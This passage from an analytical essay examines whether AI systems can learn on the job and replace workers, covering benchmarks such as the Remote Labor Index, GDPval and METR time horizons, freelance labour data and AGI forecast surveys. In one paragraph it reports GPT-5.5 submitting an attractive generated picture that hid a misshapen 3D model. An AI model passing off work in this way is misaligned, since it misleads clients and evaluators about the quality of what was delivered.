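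Employers spend far more on training people than they usually spend on adapting an AI. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and several years of residency, and in many other occupations a new employee takes years to earn back her cost. Patel put a hundred hours into his tools, which is only two and a half working weeks. Mowshowitz expected companies to invest much more in adapting AI if progress slowed, since they would no longer worry that next year's model would make the effort worthless. They would also reorganise work around what the models could do instead of waiting for a substitute for each employee. He therefore thought even models without continual learning would transform the economy.

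He guessed that learning "like a human" would take a technical advance about as large as the one that produced reasoning models. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* ranks advances of that size between routine engineering and changes as fundamental as pretrained transformers, the basis of today's language models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with most of Patel's essay but not with his dates. Patel thought there was an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of this by the end of 2028. He expected AI to surpass human programmers around the start of that year and then speed up AI research so much that an advance that would otherwise come in 2032 would arrive within months. In *AI 2027*, developers first add a round of fine-tuning every week, then every day,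 and later switch to a more elegant method.

In December, Patel called it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's learning abilities would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. But a researcher can design a machine that has abilities the researcher lacks. A more practical difficulty is that researchers need time to find out whether a system keeps improving over six months of work, unless they can simulate those months realistically.

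Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, shared Patel's doubt that much white-collar work would be automated without further progress, but he did not think human learning was different in kind. People notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He thought AI systems were worse than people at judging their own work reliably and at learning a lot from each experience, but were improving at both. He also thought an AI could probably already run a training loop that would fix its performance on Patel's podcast tasks, though no company had turned this into an easy-to-use feature.

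Greenblatt also thought that something other than learning was holding AI back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, coding agents could not match a programmer who had three hours, usually because the agents got confused, and three hours is too short for on-the-job learning to matter much.

Some of Anthropic's staff were even more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

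### Evidence from 2026

The benchmark in *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, comes closest to testing this dispute. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of assignments covering 89 roles. Each series has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one series, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the security of the result and writes a notice for customers. At each of these later levels, it reuses its earlier findings.

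All the agents had fixed weights but could carry notes and procedures from one assignment to the next. The best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the series. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2 per cent of the levels.

The agents did better at the work they attempted than these figures suggest. The best system passed 286 of the 600 levels. It finished 28 of the 120 series and was stopped by a failed level in each of the other 92, so it reached 378 levels and passed 76 per cent of them. The 222 levels it never reached count as failures. The marking was also strict, since a submission had to meet every item on a checklist that averaged 27 items.

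It is unclear how much of this was learning, because an agent could pass the fifth level using what it learned on the first four or because it already knew how to do the work. Telling a failed agent which part of the marking scheme it had missed, and letting it try again, raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 points across 17 combinations of model and software. Part of that gain may come from the second attempt rather than the feedback.

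A better way to isolate learning is to run the same model with and without its memory, as Jayaram and colleagues did. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses a similar design for unfamiliar games. It tracks how performance changes over repeated attempts and compares methods, including one that discards everything between attempts.

Mowshowitz was right that written notes can produce real improvement without changing the weights. IBM's guidelines produced a 9.5-point gain, which is large for such a simple method, although they did so by correcting procedural mistakes, and those corrections are easier to write down than an editor's taste. Greenblatt's point about other limits has also held up well. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, reached its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 without continual learning.

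Patel's claim that models do not yet learn a job as people do has also held up so far. In August 2026 he still described continual learning as a future development, and doubted that an AI that relied on notes between sessions could do a whole job as well as a person. Douglas's prediction for 2026 looks premature, while the dates Patel and Kokotajlo gave are still years away.

### How long should a trial last?

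Suppose a company gives an AI and a new employee the same 100 tasks every month. The AI has fixed weights and keeps no notes, so it completes 75 each time. The employee completes 50 in the first month, then 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95, and stays at 95.

| Month | AI | New employee | AI's total | New employee's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 60 | 150 | 110 |
| 3 | 75 | 70 | 225 | 180 |
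| 4 | 75 | 80 | 300 | 260 |
| 5 | 75 | 90 | 375 | 350 |
| 6 | 75 | 95 | 450 | 445 |
| 7 | 75 | 95 | 525 | 540 |

The AI wins any trial that ends within three months. The employee does better in every month from the fourth, but her total does not pass the AI's until the seventh. The winner of a six-month trial would therefore depend on whether the judge counted all the work or only the last month's. Ng's trial, which includes a training period but lasts only several days, would end long before the employee caught up.

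A small amount of learning would change the result considerably. If notes from the first month let the AI complete 85 tasks a month from then on, the employee would not complete more tasks per month than the AI until the fifth month, or more in total until the twelfth. Staff turnover also affects the comparison. If employees leave after six months, each completes 445 tasks against the AI's 450, and their replacement starts again at 50. An employer with that much turnover might prefer the AI even if it never improves.

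The AI might also improve because its developer releases a better model. Suppose a new version arrives every four months and completes ten more tasks than the last, until the AI also reaches 95. The employee still does better from the fourth month to the eighth, but her total never catches up with the AI's. This improvement counts for somebody tracking the economy, since the company gets the work done either way. A tester looking for general intelligence should keep the same version throughout, because the developer's progress isn't evidence of what the AI learned on the job.

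Conversely, an AI that completed 96 tasks from its first day would win a trial of any length without learning anything. Learning can affect the result of a long trial, but winning does not prove that the AI learned. The tester can make learning necessary by inventing rules and changing them during the trial, as the judge did with the parcel insurer.

A snapshot test can't measure whether an AI can learn on the job, even when it sets a high standard. Comparing the AI with an employee who has ten years' experience takes account of what she has learned, but doesn't show whether the AI could learn the same things. A snapshot also goes out of date quickly if developers start updating the model's weights every day. Patel makes this point about safety checks before release, and suggests that monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense.

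A trial in a real job includes learning if it lasts until a good new employee would have stopped improving. That takes six months in the example, but it might take only a few weeks in a call centre and would take years for a surgeon in training.

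## How well do current systems do paid work?

Researchers usually test AI on one task or project at a time, not over months in a job. They give the AI instructions and files, and people or software check its work against a professional standard. The results show how much work AI could feasibly do, but drawing conclusions about whole jobs requires further argument.

### The Remote Labor Index

The test that comes closest to replacing a worker is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They bought completed projects from freelancers, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours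 and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and does the whole project. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025, Manus had the highest rate of six agents, at 2.5 per cent. The projects it completed were cheaper than average, so it did 1.2 per cent of the work by value. Many failures were basic, such as delivering eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, or drawing houses that changed appearance from one view to the next.

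Scores have since risen quickly. The July figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
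| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise comes from better equipment. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised its drafts as a demanding client would. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run, and $50 for the other models. This setup seems fair, since an employer would also supply good tools, but it makes it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

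The rates could be too high, because evaluators spent only about 11 minutes on each project at launch and some faults are easy to miss. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was misshapen, which an evaluator would discover only by opening the model. The Center also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent.

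On the other hand, a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes do worse than the first. An ordinary professional would therefore score less than 100 per cent, so the AI's rate understates how close it is to an ordinary professional's level.

A client might use an agent that fails more than half the time if trying it is cheap. If she tries the AI first and hires a freelancer only when the result is unacceptable, she saves money on average as long as the attempt, including her time to check it, costs less than the automation rate multiplied by the freelancer's fee. For a $200 project, that limit was $32 with Fable 5 and is $83 with Fable 5.2. For a $2,000 project, it is $826 with Fable 5.2. The Center found that agents succeeded at least as often on long projects as on short ones, so the AI may be more worth trying on long projects, although they also take longer to check.

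An AI could score 100 per cent on the index and still be a poor employee. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client (such as tutoring), working in a team (such as project management) or waiting for results (such as improving a website's search ranking). Mazeika and colleagues also made sure that each brief contained enough information to do the project, whereas a freelancer often has to find out what the client really wants.

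### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more ordinary office work. It includes 1,320 tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

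For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, as good as the professional's or better in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. That model is now several generations old. Anthropic's table has newer results for a different test, AutomationBench, which covers business workflows. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 per cent on it, and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 per cent.

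GDPval counts ties in the AI's favour, so an AI that equalled the professionals would score above 50 per cent. If a share t of comparisons were ties, it would score (1 + t)/2, which is 55 per cent when one comparison in ten is a tie. The judgements are also noisy, since the experts agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time.

In autumn 2025, the best score was 47.6 per cent on GDPval but only 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, even though GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were tested on both. The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve animation, 3D models or other visual work, which the agents were bad at checking. In the same month, somebody could have cited GDPval to argue that AI nearly matched professionals, or the Remote Labor Index to argue that it could do almost none of their work.

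GDPval gives the AI the full context of each task, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they gave it less context. They also excluded tasks that require much unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or communication with other people. A task for the dental receptionist might be to write to patients about a new cancellation policy, but not to notice that most cancellations happen because one dentist always runs late.

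### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that an AI can do. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Length means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, then lets each AI attempt every task several times. It fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

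p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the AI's chance of success, t is now the time the task takes a person, and b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h.

Suppose h is 40 hours and b is 1. The AI then has an 80 per cent chance of completing a ten-hour task, but a 99 per cent chance only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. An employer who can't tolerate mistakes would care more about the 24-minute figure than the 40-hour one. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

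The chance of success is an average over different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that among tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about two hours, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks the model always succeeded at could rely on it for those.

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had too few long tasks to test such a capable model.

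METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

The speed of progress is more certain than the length of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every alternative assumption. But a systematic error as large as the variation in how fast people work would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

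It is also unclear how far the horizons apply outside software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, confirms that the time a person needs for a software task is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in freelance projects. Agents needed only minutes to produce some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music that a skilled person can write down quickly.

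METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, and its human times are for somebody new to the project, not an employee who knows the company's code. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on METR's tests with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the test-based horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam estimated METR horizons from other benchmarks, but METR's warnings also suggest that the gap should be large.

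METR's new test also includes work that requires judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies find it hard to train AI for such work because nobody can check the results automatically.

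### Trials in a shop or on a long project

None of the three tests includes lasting consequences for mistakes. An employee may have to deal with the effects of a mistake months later, explain it to colleagues and perhaps lose her job over it. A freelancer who faked a picture of a bathroom would risk a bad review and her next commission, while GPT-5.5 could fail only one of 240 projects by doing so.

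Experiments that put AI in charge of a small business come closer to real paid work, because they involve colleagues and lasting consequences. Wiblin (2026) discusses simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He calls the experiments odd, but thinks they are the best attempts so far to measure how AI handles messy work. However, a single café has no control group, so if it loses money, nobody knows whether a human manager would have made a profit there.

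Anthropic says that in its own testing, Fable 5.2 ran loosely defined engineering projects for days and coordinated hundreds or even more than a thousand other agents. To test Imas, Koh and Legg's argument about coordination, Anthropic would also have to report how much output grew with each extra agent.

### Evidence from the labour market

Data from Upwork are especially useful because most of the Remote Labor Index came from there. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7 per cent. Education, experience and ratings predicted who got hired less well than before, while hourly rate predicted it better. Demand also shifted towards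 cheaper freelancers.

AI agents that do whole projects are unlikely to explain much of this fall in demand. The best published automation rate before July 2026 was 4.2 per cent, so for nearly all of the period agents could complete very few of the projects in the index. They were better at writing than at most other work, which may account for some of the lost demand. But clients can also use chatbots to do small jobs themselves instead of posting them.

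虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article about freelance platforms, gives this explanation and reports that Upwork told investors AI was reducing activity on contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, but all postings fell by 19.1 per cent, so entry-level postings fell by only about 13 per cent relative to all postings. The general decline could be due to AI, weaker demand for freelancers or clients moving to other platforms. Siddiq and Zhang's data also span the end of the pandemic boom in remote work and a sharp rise in interest rates, both of which could have reduced demand without AI.

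Some freelance work has grown. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds larger budgets for projects that involve AI. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher than for similar work without AI, but hourly rates were only 1.5 per cent higher. Freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days, so the projects seem to be bigger rather than better paid. This may be because clients with big projects are more likely to ask for AI. Upwork (2026) also told investors that its business was moving towards larger clients and more complex work.

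OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs, and concludes that the early evidence shows no simple pattern of displacement. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits the studies in which junior employment fell in occupations exposed to AI while senior employment held steady. Those studies can't easily establish why firms hired fewer beginners, because a firm's payroll would look the same whether AI already did the work, managers expected it to soon, or the firm had hired too many people in 2021.

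### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this was a claim about history, not a test result. Brockman suggested that people might look back on Astra as the beginning of an era, but he also said "For me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang soon declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that Brockman, like Huang, did not specify a definition or test.

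The Society therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed, including Nilsson's employment test. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed another, a list of ten very different tasks, and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Apart from Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the evidence was mostly scores on other benchmarks, such as 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. For Turing's test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

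It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and OpenAI had then used Astra to formalise and check it. Marcus's imagined collection of specialists raises the same problem, because the things AI can do may be spread across several systems.

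The most relevant result for a worker-replacement test is Astra's score on the Remote Labor Index, which Anthropic published two months later. Astra did about a fifth of the projects as well as a professional. That is an improvement on 2.5 per cent a year earlier, but it is far from most economically valuable work.

Other definitions of AGI give different answers. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster. He meant this partly as a criticism, but an employer would gladly pay for the speed.

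### Which versions of the test has AI passed?

AI does not yet meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires it to outperform people at most economically valuable work, including physical work. Fable 5.2 matched or beat the professional on only 41.3 per cent of the freelance projects. Epoch AI estimated that people could do 34 per cent of tasks remotely. If AI could do 41.3 per cent of those, it could do about 14 per cent of all tasks. The share might be higher if tasks were weighted by wages, since remote jobs tend to pay well, but it would probably still be far below half.

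AI does not pass Nilsson's test either, since his list of jobs includes dishwasher and home health aide. The closest result to this kind of work in Anthropic's table is from a robotics simulator, where Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent. Nilsson also wanted to track the fraction of jobs that machines could do. The evidence doesn't establish that fraction even for desk jobs, because completing a freelance project isn't the same as doing a whole job.

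Aschenbrenner's remote worker should be able to do any job people do at a computer, and current systems can't. METR couldn't get a useful evaluation out of any model, which suggests that current systems also fall short of his narrower standard, an automated AI researcher. Whether they would pass Ng's test is still undecided. An agent that keeps notes might learn call-centre work in a few days, but finding out would require a trial.

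Current systems pass weaker tests. They can do many well-described software tasks that would take a skilled newcomer a day, and in 2025 they performed nearly as well as experts on some office work. If the next model improves on Fable 5.2 by as much as Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1, it will complete nearly two thirds of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. People who doubt that it can replace a worker will then have to base their argument on the parts of a job that the index leaves out.

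## How far does the choice of threshold move forecasts?

No current system passes the Charter's or Nilsson's version of the worker-replacement test, so we can only forecast when one will. Median forecasts range from the early 2030s to 2116. Different thresholds explain some of that range, but the largest gap is between answers to two questions that mean almost the same thing.

### Every task or every occupation

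*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey answered in October 2023 by 2,778 AI researchers who had published the year before in one of six leading conferences and journals. The results appeared in a journal in 2025, but the forecasts are now three years old and mainly of historical interest.

Respondents answered one of two randomly assigned questions about human-level AI. One group of 1,714 gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other group, of 774, gave dates for the full automation of labour. An occupation counted as automatable once unaided machines could "accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and labour was fully automated once this held for all occupations. Grace and colleagues told both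 groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with jury service.

The combined forecast for HLMI gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, the dates were 2037 and 2116.

This is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task could do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. It could come slightly earlier if a machine did a job better overall but remained worse at some minor part of it. But respondents put it 69 years later. Each person answered only one of the questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable. The gap is not a fluke, since it was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

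The raw answers show the same pattern. Half of each group gave the year in which they expected a certain probability, and the other half gave the probability for a certain year. The table shows the median answers, from Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
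| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The format of the question also had a large effect. Researchers who gave years put even odds on HLMI within 20 years, while those who gave probabilities put even odds on it within 40.

### Why the answers differ

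Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the other group may have allowed for wars or a ban on AI research. This can't explain much of the gap, because respondents would have to put the probability of disruption at about 80 per cent to lower a 50 per cent chance within 40 years to a 10 per cent chance within 50.

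Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, the occupation group also gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Somebody who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all of them. The HLMI group wasn't asked these questions first, and may have pictured typical tasks instead of the hardest ones.

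That probably explains part of the gap, but the answers about AI researchers suggest there was another cause. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that the median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10 per cent chance by 2043. The HLMI group gave 10 and 30 per cent for the same years. Respondents therefore thought machines were less likely to be able to do this one job than to be able to do every task.

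80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, or may not have thought carefully. The first explanation would require them to ignore an explicit instruction, and it doesn't fit their answers about AI researchers, whose employers would hardly insist on a human. More likely, the word "occupation" made respondents think of things that a list of tasks leaves out, such as learning how a workplace operates, dealing with colleagues and being responsible for the result. Some may also have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people. The survey did not ask respondents for their reasons, so this is a guess.

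Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of one question and pools the answers. The pooled forecast gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. He worries that separate results let readers choose the date they prefer. Of the 20 articles he looked at that cited the survey, six gave only the HLMI forecast, one gave both forecasts and 13 gave neither.

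Pooling prevents such selective quotation, but if the two groups had different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either event. Even the 2116 date is an average that is close to few respondents' own views. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 and found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has more recent dates. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). In April and May 2026, it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

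- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is more specific than the Charter's about what a worker-replacement test requires, since it sets the level of worker, the share of tasks and the cost. The cost limit is so high that AI could meet the definition well before firms had a reason to replace anyone.

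The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' answers imply even odds of AGI by around 2057, not 2050. The experts put the chance that AGI happens at all at 80 per cent and, if it does happen, the chance that it happens by 2050 at 50 per cent, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40 per cent. For even odds overall, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent, which happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065.

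The question is also about what the panel will agree on, and the panel could take years to agree after the system exists. The reaction to the AGI claims of September 2026 suggests that some experts wouldn't accept the system immediately.

An earlier LEAP question asked forecasters what percentage of the panel would choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match for AI progress by then. The institute drew criticism for reporting the average answers as probabilities, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the two differ. Suppose one forecaster is sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 30 per cent chance that everyone will choose it and a 70 per cent chance that nobody will. Both would answer 30 per cent, but the first is certain that "rapid" will not win a majority. The LEAP team corrected the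 wording and maintained that its main findings stood. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this error because it asks for a probability directly.

### Metaculus and FutureSearch

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gives much earlier dates. In February 2026, the combined forecast on its main AGI question was a 25 per cent chance by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. The question has four conditions, one of which requires general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours considers this set of conditions both too strict and too loose. An AI that could do any remote job would fail if robotics lagged behind. An AI that met all four conditions might still be unable to do most remote jobs, because none of the conditions covers long projects or original scientific ideas.

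Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which sets a lower threshold. In December 2025, its median forecast was October 2027, five or six years earlier than the median for the main question. Since the same community answers both questions, the gap is a fair indication of how much the threshold affects its forecasts.

Other groups have used Metaculus's main definition and given very different dates. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by about 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave about 28 per cent by 2030. The definition can't explain this 18-year gap because both groups used the same one. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts may explain some of it.

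FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks how individual forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, have changed their minds. It applies one definition to all of them, that most purely cognitive labour "is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". FutureSearch admits that this definition fits some of them only loosely. It clearly fits Metaculus poorly, since the Metaculus question on the same chart also includes robotics.

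The tracker is more reliable for following one forecaster over time, since people tend to keep their own definitions. Most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Over the rest of 2025, several moved them later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. FutureSearch points out that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next update, because if she can, she should make the change now.

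### Scott Alexander's forecast

In June 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published forecast dates for several thresholds in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Because one person made all the forecasts at the same time, they show the effect of the threshold more clearly than comparing surveys does.

Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. The diffusion gap is the time from AGI until AI actually does at least half of knowledge-work jobs. The superhuman gap is the time from AGI until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields, though a single system doesn't have to cover them all.

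| Forecast | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Diffusion gap | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Not given |
| Superhuman gap | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |

He bases his estimate of the diffusion gap on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that figure because AI has spread faster than the computer did at the same stage. The gap could be shorter because companies that bought computers had to find technicians and security experts, whereas AGI could do that work itself and train the staff. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer gap. He gives no 75 per cent figure because he thinks other changes would by then have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

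The comparison with computers may make ten years seem more achievable than it is. Computers counted as adopted once people used them at work, but Alexander's gap closes only when AI does half of the jobs. An accountant who uses a chatbot every day has adopted AI, but her job doesn't count toward that half because she still has it.

He expects the superhuman gap to be short because AI has often gone from a child's level to an expert's within a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, machines went from first beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. Because his median for this gap is shorter than his median for diffusion, he concludes that superhuman AI will probably arrive before AGI has finished spreading. Comparing medians does not prove this, but his other figures give it a probability of roughly 60 to 65 per cent if the two gaps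 are independent.

### Why the medians don't add up

Alexander's median date for AGI plus his median diffusion gap comes to 2044. Medians don't generally add up, so he may not give even odds of AI doing half of knowledge work by then. Suppose, to simplify his forecast, that AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2034 or 2050, and that the diffusion gap is equally likely to be 2, 10 or 30 years. The medians are 2034 and ten years, as in his forecast. The table shows when AI would be doing half of the work.

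| AGI arrives | Gap of 2 years | Gap of 10 years | Gap of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2030 | 2038 | 2058 |
| 2034 | 2036 | 2044 | 2064 |
| 2050 | 2052 | 2060 | 2080 |

If the gap does not depend on when AGI arrives, all nine dates are equally likely. Only four of them are 2044 or earlier, and the median is 2052. The long gaps are much further above the median gap than the short ones are below it, so they make the median of the total later.

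The answer can change if the date of AGI and the length of the gap are related. If an early AGI always came with a short gap and a late AGI with a long one, the possible dates would be 2030, 2044 and 2080, and adding the medians would give the correct median of 2044. This might happen if AI that speeds up its own development also speeds up its adoption. But a late AGI could also spread quickly, because companies would have had decades to get used to weaker systems. If the latest AGI came with the shortest gap and the earliest with the longest, the median would be 2052 again.

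Alexander also describes the scenario he considers most likely, with AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. Both dates are earlier than his medians suggest, because the most likely date can be well before the median when a forecast allows for very long delays. Comparing his 2031 with another person's median could therefore suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist.

### What economists expect after the threshold

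Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about the economy separately from AI's abilities. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Respondents gave overall forecasts for the American economy, then separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

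In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can outdo all freelance programmers, customer-service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people. The scenario describes what AI could do, whether or not employers have adopted it, and it nearly meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

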